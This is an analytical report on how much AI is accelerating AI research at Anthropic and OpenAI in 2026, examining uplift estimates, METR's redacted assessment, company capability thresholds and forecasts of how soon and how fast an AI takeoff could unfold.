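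Other estimates of uplift are lower, though most are older. In a survey published by METR (2026) in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. They reported a larger effect on speed, with a median of 3 times, which is one reason to ask what a figure like 12 measures. Speed and value can differ because a person who finishes a task three times as fast may have chosen to do it only because AI made it easy.

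Code output gives another estimate of uplift. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this increase implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If agents write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before, the true uplift is smaller.

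### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

Cotra begins with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half a unit of progress per year. If total progress doubles to two units a year and training compute still contributes half a unit, algorithms have to contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the progress, they now have to improve 2.5 times as fast. This gives a range of 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to between 2 and 3 because the size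 of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

She then accounts for experiments by using a Cobb–Douglas formula that weights labour and experiment compute equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. An uplift of 4 to 9 would be enough at the start, but keeping up the faster pace requires a larger uplift each month. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift would be about 10 after several months, but says it could plausibly be much more or much less.

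Cotra's last step is the hardest to check because she doesn't give a formula for it in the main text, but the growth model from earlier in this report provides a rough test. Suppose that Anthropic's algorithms are now half a year ahead of where the old pace would have taken them. The remaining ideas are harder by the amount that half a year's growth in research effort used to offset. If effort tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, offsetting that difficulty now takes about 1.7 times as much effort. Since the extra effort has to come from labour alone, labour has to be multiplied by the square of 1.7, or about 3. Cotra's range of 4 to 9 then becomes 12 to 27, so her 10 is fairly low under these assumptions.

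The result also depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with experiments. These are the uplifts needed before any allowance for harder ideas:

| Exponent for labour | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | Algorithms improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| One third | 8 | 27 |

No uplift would be enough in the CES example with σ = 0.5, because unlimited labour only doubles the pace there. So if METR's estimate and Cotra's assumption about experiment compute are both right, that example understates how far thinking can replace experiments.

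In Cotra's sense, an uplift of 10 is like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company. If λ = 0.6 to account for duplicated work, a company would need about 46 times as many people to get the same effect. This fits Cotra's remark that Anthropic probably could not have achieved this by hiring.

Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. This is weak confirmation, since the staff figure comes from emoji votes and hers could easily be 4 or 27. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. And when Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from an earlier model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that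 the company's staff were working as if they were four times faster. Either the uplift rose very quickly after that, or researchers outside Anthropic had underestimated it, or something besides AI contributed more to the acceleration than METR thinks.

### Whether more research compute explains it

More chips for experiments may explain some of the acceleration. Tadepalli objects to METR's attribution, arguing that growth in research compute brings AI's share below half.

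METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because a company can increase the compute for its training runs at the old rate while giving its researchers far more chips for experiments. Those experiments lead to better algorithms, so the next model improves faster even though the size of its training run stays on the old trend. Experiments can also use much more of a company's compute than final training runs do, as the estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests.

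The effect could be large under Cotra's own assumptions. Suppose that algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as before and that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

| Experiment compute, compared with its old trend | Labour uplift needed | Labour's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 6.3 | 100% |
| 2 times | 3.1 | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 50% |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 24% |

The shares compare labour and experiment compute on a logarithmic scale because their effects multiply. Labour's share falls below half once experiment compute is more than 2.5 times its old trend. AI's share would be even lower, because some of the extra labour comes from hiring faster than before.

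This objection holds only if the extra compute goes to experiments. Companies also use research compute to run AI agents, and growth in that use is growth in AI labour, not a competing explanation. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI increased a hundredfold, which shows how quickly this use can grow. Combining the two uses in one total could make AI's contribution look much too small.

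Even with separate figures, the gain could not be divided cleanly between AI and extra chips. If people used to leave ideas untested because they took two days to code, extra chips alone would have helped little. Once AI writes the code, the chips become more useful. Most of the gain could then require both, so a single percentage for either would be somewhat arbitrary.

METR considered experiment compute, at least as a possible bottleneck, and may well have allowed for its growth in the 80% guess. Readers can't tell, because Anthropic redacted the reasoning. The claim that AI is the main cause therefore depends more on trusting METR than the claim of an acceleration does.

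### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they did. METR says that much of this material has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

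Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. A description of a new training method could plausibly help them do so. It is less obvious why a yearly growth rate for experiment compute would help a competitor much, though it could reveal something about Anthropic's strategy.

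The redactions matter most for METR's finding about the next 12 months. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress in that period. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in the result. Because the details are redacted, outsiders can't tell whether METR found that experiments had come to need less compute, that Anthropic had plenty of chips, or that ideas were still easy to find. These findings would have very different implications for how long the acceleration could last.

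METR also disclosed several problems with the process. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR added that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies.

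### How much work AI does by itself

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published their own measures of how much research AI does. In September, Anthropic introduced an index based on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels. At the third level, AI collaborates with people, and at the fourth, it leads a task from start to finish under supervision. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share of work at the fourth level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* adds that the two levels together covered more than 90% of the work and that more than 30,000 agents were active at any one time.

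Claude's share of the work does not translate directly into a speed-up. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly, the remaining 74% would still limit the speed-up to 1.35 times. A doubling of speed would have to come mostly from faster work on tasks that people and Claude do together, which agrees with what staff told METR. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so rating errors could affect the index.

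OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report, claimed that the company had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It said that people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. A second report, which OpenAI published under the same main title on 18 November, gives estimates by the time a person would need for the task (OpenAI calls the uneven results a jagged frontier):

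| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied a good deal by type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs, 72% for answering technical questions, 35% for launching training runs, 29% for building environments to train and test models, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

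These differences make the overall rise harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. For example, if agents only monitored training runs and wrote code for running models, with the success rates above, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 40% of tasks would raise overall success from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. If staff instead gave better agents harder work, the overall rise would understate the improvement. A fixed set of tasks would remove this problem, but it would gradually become less representative of what researchers do.

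OpenAI's researchers use agents much more than they did in May. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the company's list prices, up from $1,500 in September. The top tenth used about $23,000 or more a day. The typical researcher's agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. These figures measure the amount of agent work, so they could rise quickly even if much of the extra work were of little use.

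A more careful question at OpenAI produced a much lower figure than Anthropic's polls. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their access to the best coding agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives median answers of 40% of their team or 30% of their compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as the full team without agents, the uplift is about 1.7. People may be reluctant to say they would dismiss colleagues, but even so, this is hard to reconcile with an uplift of 10 or 12. Anthropic's agents may be more useful than OpenAI's, but the wording of the question probably explains part of the difference, since deciding what to give up requires more thought than choosing an emoji.

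OpenAI also asked where the main ideas for its models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

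This is weak evidence about how much such ideas contributed, because the researchers judged from memory who had thought of what. But it shows where to look for a change from assistance to more independent research. Staff still thought they were better than the agents at choosing what to investigate, though one said they had no confidence that this would last.

OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the capabilities index. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models across the industry have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's pace is about 17% faster, much less than the near doubling at Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the two periods overlap and the indexes may differ. But it fits the idea that part of Anthropic's acceleration was a recovery from slow progress before late 2025. It also shows that agents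 can do several times as much work without a similar increase in the pace of results.

### What the companies' thresholds require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links the company's safety measures to what its models can do. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, reaching the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

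Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. These positions are closer than they sound, because METR's central figures are almost exactly at the threshold and its uncertainty extends well to either side.

Whether the policy's threshold has been met could easily depend on its wording. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If Anthropic progressed faster earlier, the required pace is higher than twice METR's baseline. The policy also covers overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. If progress is twice as fast but AI is responsible for only 80% of the increase, AI alone would have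 made it 1.8 times as fast. Whether that is enough depends on whether the factor of 2 applies to all progress or only to AI's part in it. But the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and an expected doubling is enough.

Anthropic had faced the same issue in the summer. In its public risk report in August, it stated that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

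METR had also read a private version of the risk report. According to Brinsa, that version's central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's overall verdict that the public report "understates the level of acceleration".

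A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements. A threshold at exactly 2 therefore gives a company a lot of freedom to decide which side it is on, unless the policy also specifies the measure, the baseline and how to treat uncertainty. METR (2026) had raised a related problem in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. In his November statement, McCandlish promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position on the policy.

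OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI has assigned this level to GPT-6.2 Astra. In an internal poll that closely matched this definition, 27 of 28 researchers chose the latest internal model over a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model.

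The High threshold depends on how useful a model is, so a company can reach it without measurably speeding up its progress, for example if the team still spends most of its time waiting for experiments. The Critical threshold is closer to what people usually mean by recursive self-improvement. It requires either an AI research scientist better than any human one, or an improvement as large as a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is far from a fivefold acceleration.

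## How long the interval could be

How soon AI becomes far more capable than people depends on how much progress that still requires and on whether the pace keeps rising. METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled at Anthropic, but forecasters who accept this can still disagree about how long the rest will take, partly because they start and stop the clock at different points. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and later updates from the same group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, use these milestones:

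| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work |
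| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Two forecasters could agree completely even if one predicts three years from the first milestone to the last and the other predicts one year from the second to the third. Takeoff in the plain sense begins with AI about as capable as people, which falls somewhere between the first milestone and the third.

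Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists other endpoints that people have in mind, such as AI's effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The delay between any of the four milestones and these endpoints isn't fixed. A company could have a superintelligent system for months before it changed much outside the company's computers.

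### From speed-up to calendar time

Suppose two milestones are six years apart at the pace of progress before AI helped much with research. If that pace doubles and stays there, closing the gap takes three years. If it doubles at the start and again after each third of the gap, the thirds take 12, six and three months, for a total of 1.75 years. If a bottleneck prevented any increase after the first doubling, the gap would again take three years.

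The same calculation works for other gaps and other patterns:

| Pace | 3-year gap | 6-year gap | 12-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old pace | 1.5 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| Starts at twice, doubles after every two years' worth of progress | 1.25 years | 1.75 years | Just under 2 years |
| The same, but never above four times the old pace | 1.25 years | 2 years | 3.5 years |
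| Starts at twice, doubles after every year's worth of progress | 10.5 months | Just under 1 year | Just under 1 year |

In the top row, doubling the width of the gap doubles the time it takes to cross. In the second row, the width hardly matters, because the total stays below two years for any gap. Someone who is sure that the acceleration will compound can therefore be fairly confident about the length of takeoff without knowing how wide the gap to superintelligence is. In the third row, a ceiling on the pace makes the width important again.

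The interval also depends on the starting pace. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If the pace then doubles after every two years' worth of progress, a gap that would take six years to cross at the old pace takes about 2.7 years from a start at 1.3 times that pace, and 14 months from a start at 3 times.

In the 1.75-year case, progress runs at twice the old rate for the first year, more than half of the total time, before the pace doubles again. People living through that year would see the same steady progress if a bottleneck were about to hold the pace there permanently.

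### Estimates of how long takeoff lasts

Davidson published a detailed estimate in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). According to the summary in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. "Can do" means that the AI is clever enough in principle, even if nobody has adapted it to the job or given it a robot body.

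Davidson's model builds on an earlier one, Biological Anchors, which compared the computing power that human-level AI might need with the growth of the computing power available for training. Davidson added the feedback from AI systems that help with AI research. In a model of this kind, the length of takeoff depends mainly on how much more effective compute the second AI needs than the first. If it needs 10,000 times as much, and effective compute grows tenfold every year, takeoff lasts four years without feedback. If it needs only 100 times as much, takeoff lasts two years without feedback. AI's help with research shortens both times. The true ratio is hard to estimate before anyone has built the second AI.

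Davidson starts the interval early, when AI can do a fifth of all jobs but may still be poor at research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a later estimate for Forethought, starts it when AI can do all AI research. The paper models a software feedback loop using four main inputs: the initial speed-up from automating research, the returns parameter r, the distance to the limits of software efficiency, and the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel.

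*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a best guess of a 60% chance that the self-improvement loop would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means all the progress the field has recently made in a year, including gains from bigger computers, but the loop has to match it through software alone. If software has recently supplied half of all progress, making three years of progress in one would require software to improve six times as fast as before, and making ten would require it to improve 20 times as fast. Any growth in computing power during that year would add to the total.

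The capabilities AI would have at the end of the interval are even harder to estimate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives Greenblatt's guess at what a millionfold gain in software efficiency might mean. A company might begin with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. It would end with 30 million, thinking 120 times as fast as people. Each would surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one.

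Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the numbers. The value of r largely determines whether progress accelerates, and the distance to the limits of software determines how long it can continue. They estimated that distance by interviewing people about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then asking others to review the results. In a reply to a reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them accepted that the uncertainty about this input is far wider than the model's range. A wider range would put more probability on very large explosions. It should affect the 20% figure for ten years of progress more than the 60% figure for three, because three years of progress would leave software much further from its limits.

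The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes a takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a single year, 2027. In the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting later and lasting about a year and a half instead of a year. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to 75%.

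The group's December 2025 model gave a longer interval. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese trade-press article, reports representative dates of May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, a little over three years apart. This gap is only a rough guide to the typical interval in the simulations, because those that reach the Automated Coder early may also have short takeoffs.

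In August 2026, the group revised its model, making very short takeoffs less likely in it. A better algorithm now helps only after a company has trained a new AI system with it, a delay that Ord calls generation time. This delay matters little when algorithms improve at twice the old pace, but a great deal when a year's worth of improvements arrives every month and each training run lasts three months.

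### Forecasts of when takeoff starts

A forecast of the start can move by years without any change in the expected length. In the August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
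| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters work closely together and share a model, yet their medians differ by more than two years and their 90% dates by 40 years. Their medians also change over time. Kokotajlo's was late 2029 at the beginning of the year and mid-2028 in April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

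One of their methods is simple enough to check by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂( (uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1) )

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present coding uplift of 2, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The base-2 logarithm of 19 gives about 4.2 doublings, so the wait is about 21 months, until May 2028. The date depends most on the doubling time. Surveys at Anthropic suggested about 3.5 months, even after a correction for one unusually strong model, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo used five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

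After METR's report in November, the group moved its forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. For Lifland, that was a change of about three years. They used several methods:

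| Method | Date for Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work Claude leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

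Research taste is skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on figures from Anthropic. If staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if METR gave AI too much of the credit, several of the dates would change together.

February 2027 is the least convincing date. The full model gave the November speed-up a very low probability, so the simulations that match it are unusual. In a typical matching simulation, AI's research taste had already reached that of a median human researcher by September 2026. An error in the model might explain the mismatch better than an AI that good. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted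 date moved later.

Their forecast puts the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If that AI arrives by then and the Superhuman AI Researcher comes first, in 2027, the interval between the two is less than a year.

Todd also expected an early start. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but before METR's report, he expected an intelligence explosion in three to four years if trends continued, and in one to two if they accelerated. He thought AI was then making researchers about 1.6 times as productive and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Todd extended Anthropic's figures after METR's report and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end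 of that year.

Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, gave a series of lectures in November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises his view that AI will probably improve much faster within a year or two, as it begins to automate AI research. This is compatible with his earlier argument against sudden jumps. Mowshowitz is a little more cautious and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

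### Superintelligence within a year

The shortest widely discussed estimate is Cotra's. The day after METR's report, she wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She considers it a reasonable default that better AI will keep speeding up researchers, who will then produce better AI sooner. In the earlier table, a total of one year requires the pace to double after every year's worth of progress. If the pace doubles after every two years' worth, a six-year gap takes 21 months.

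There is little evidence on which of these is closer. Lifland and colleagues used AI speed-ups of 1.2 for May and 1.7 for November, a rise of half a doubling in six months. At about twice the old pace, six months bring a year's worth of progress, so a full doubling would need about two years' worth. That fits the slower pattern. But part of the rise may only reflect better information, because the May figure resembles outside researchers' spring estimates, while the November figure comes from METR's work inside Anthropic. One doubling of the pace also doesn't mean that another will follow.

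Cotra's own assumptions show how much a further doubling would take. With compute on its old trend and algorithms previously supplying half of all progress, her method gives these figures:

| Overall pace | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 15 times | 225 times |

As ideas get harder to find, uplift must grow just to keep the pace of progress steady. These figures leave that out, so rising uplift alone doesn't show that the pace is rising. But AI labour can grow far faster than a human workforce. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift had roughly doubled in a few months, and going from 9 to 49 takes fewer than two and a half doublings. If the reports are accurate and the trend continues, the second row could be less than a year away, and more chips for experiments would bring it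 closer.

Cotra's estimate is most sensitive to the assumption that extra AI labour keeps turning into faster progress at about the same rate, even when labour has grown much more than the supply of experiments. If labour and experiments are strong complements, the pace of progress levels off. She calls her uplift figure very uncertain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as wanting "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". The same article reports that most people worried about extreme risks from AI still think these are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

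### Weeks, or many years

A paper from September 2026 describes a still faster pace, but as a scenario rather than a forecast. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that in this scenario a year's worth of advances happens in weeks. The paper's authors include Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level in research, a developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers.

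A year's progress in a little over three weeks is 16 times the old pace. If progress starts at twice the old pace and doubles in speed after every two years' worth of progress, it takes 21 months to reach 16 times, by which point a six-year gap has closed. A takeoff can therefore reach this pace even if the interval lasts nearly two years. Hinton and his co-authors consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, and list limited computing power, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs as possible obstacles. Slow training runs are the most direct obstacle to the weeks-long scenario.

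Naam expects a later start. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares popular forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Forecasts based on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI can complete, imply that AI will soon handle tasks that take a person years. Naam finds that the tasks AI completes reliably inside these companies are far shorter. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicts. He suggests that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, while real work is messier.

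This is good evidence against using benchmark trends to predict when full automation will arrive. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding about Anthropic, because a company can speed up a lot by giving agents many short tasks and having people connect them. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

Naam's data concern when AI could take over research, but his earlier estimate of the feedback loop also affects how long takeoff would last. If the loop is as weak as he calculated in September, the pace would depend mostly on how fast companies add chips and people. If those additions kept progress at twice the old pace, a six-year gap would take three years to close and a 12-year gap would take six. He thinks even this would be incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology.
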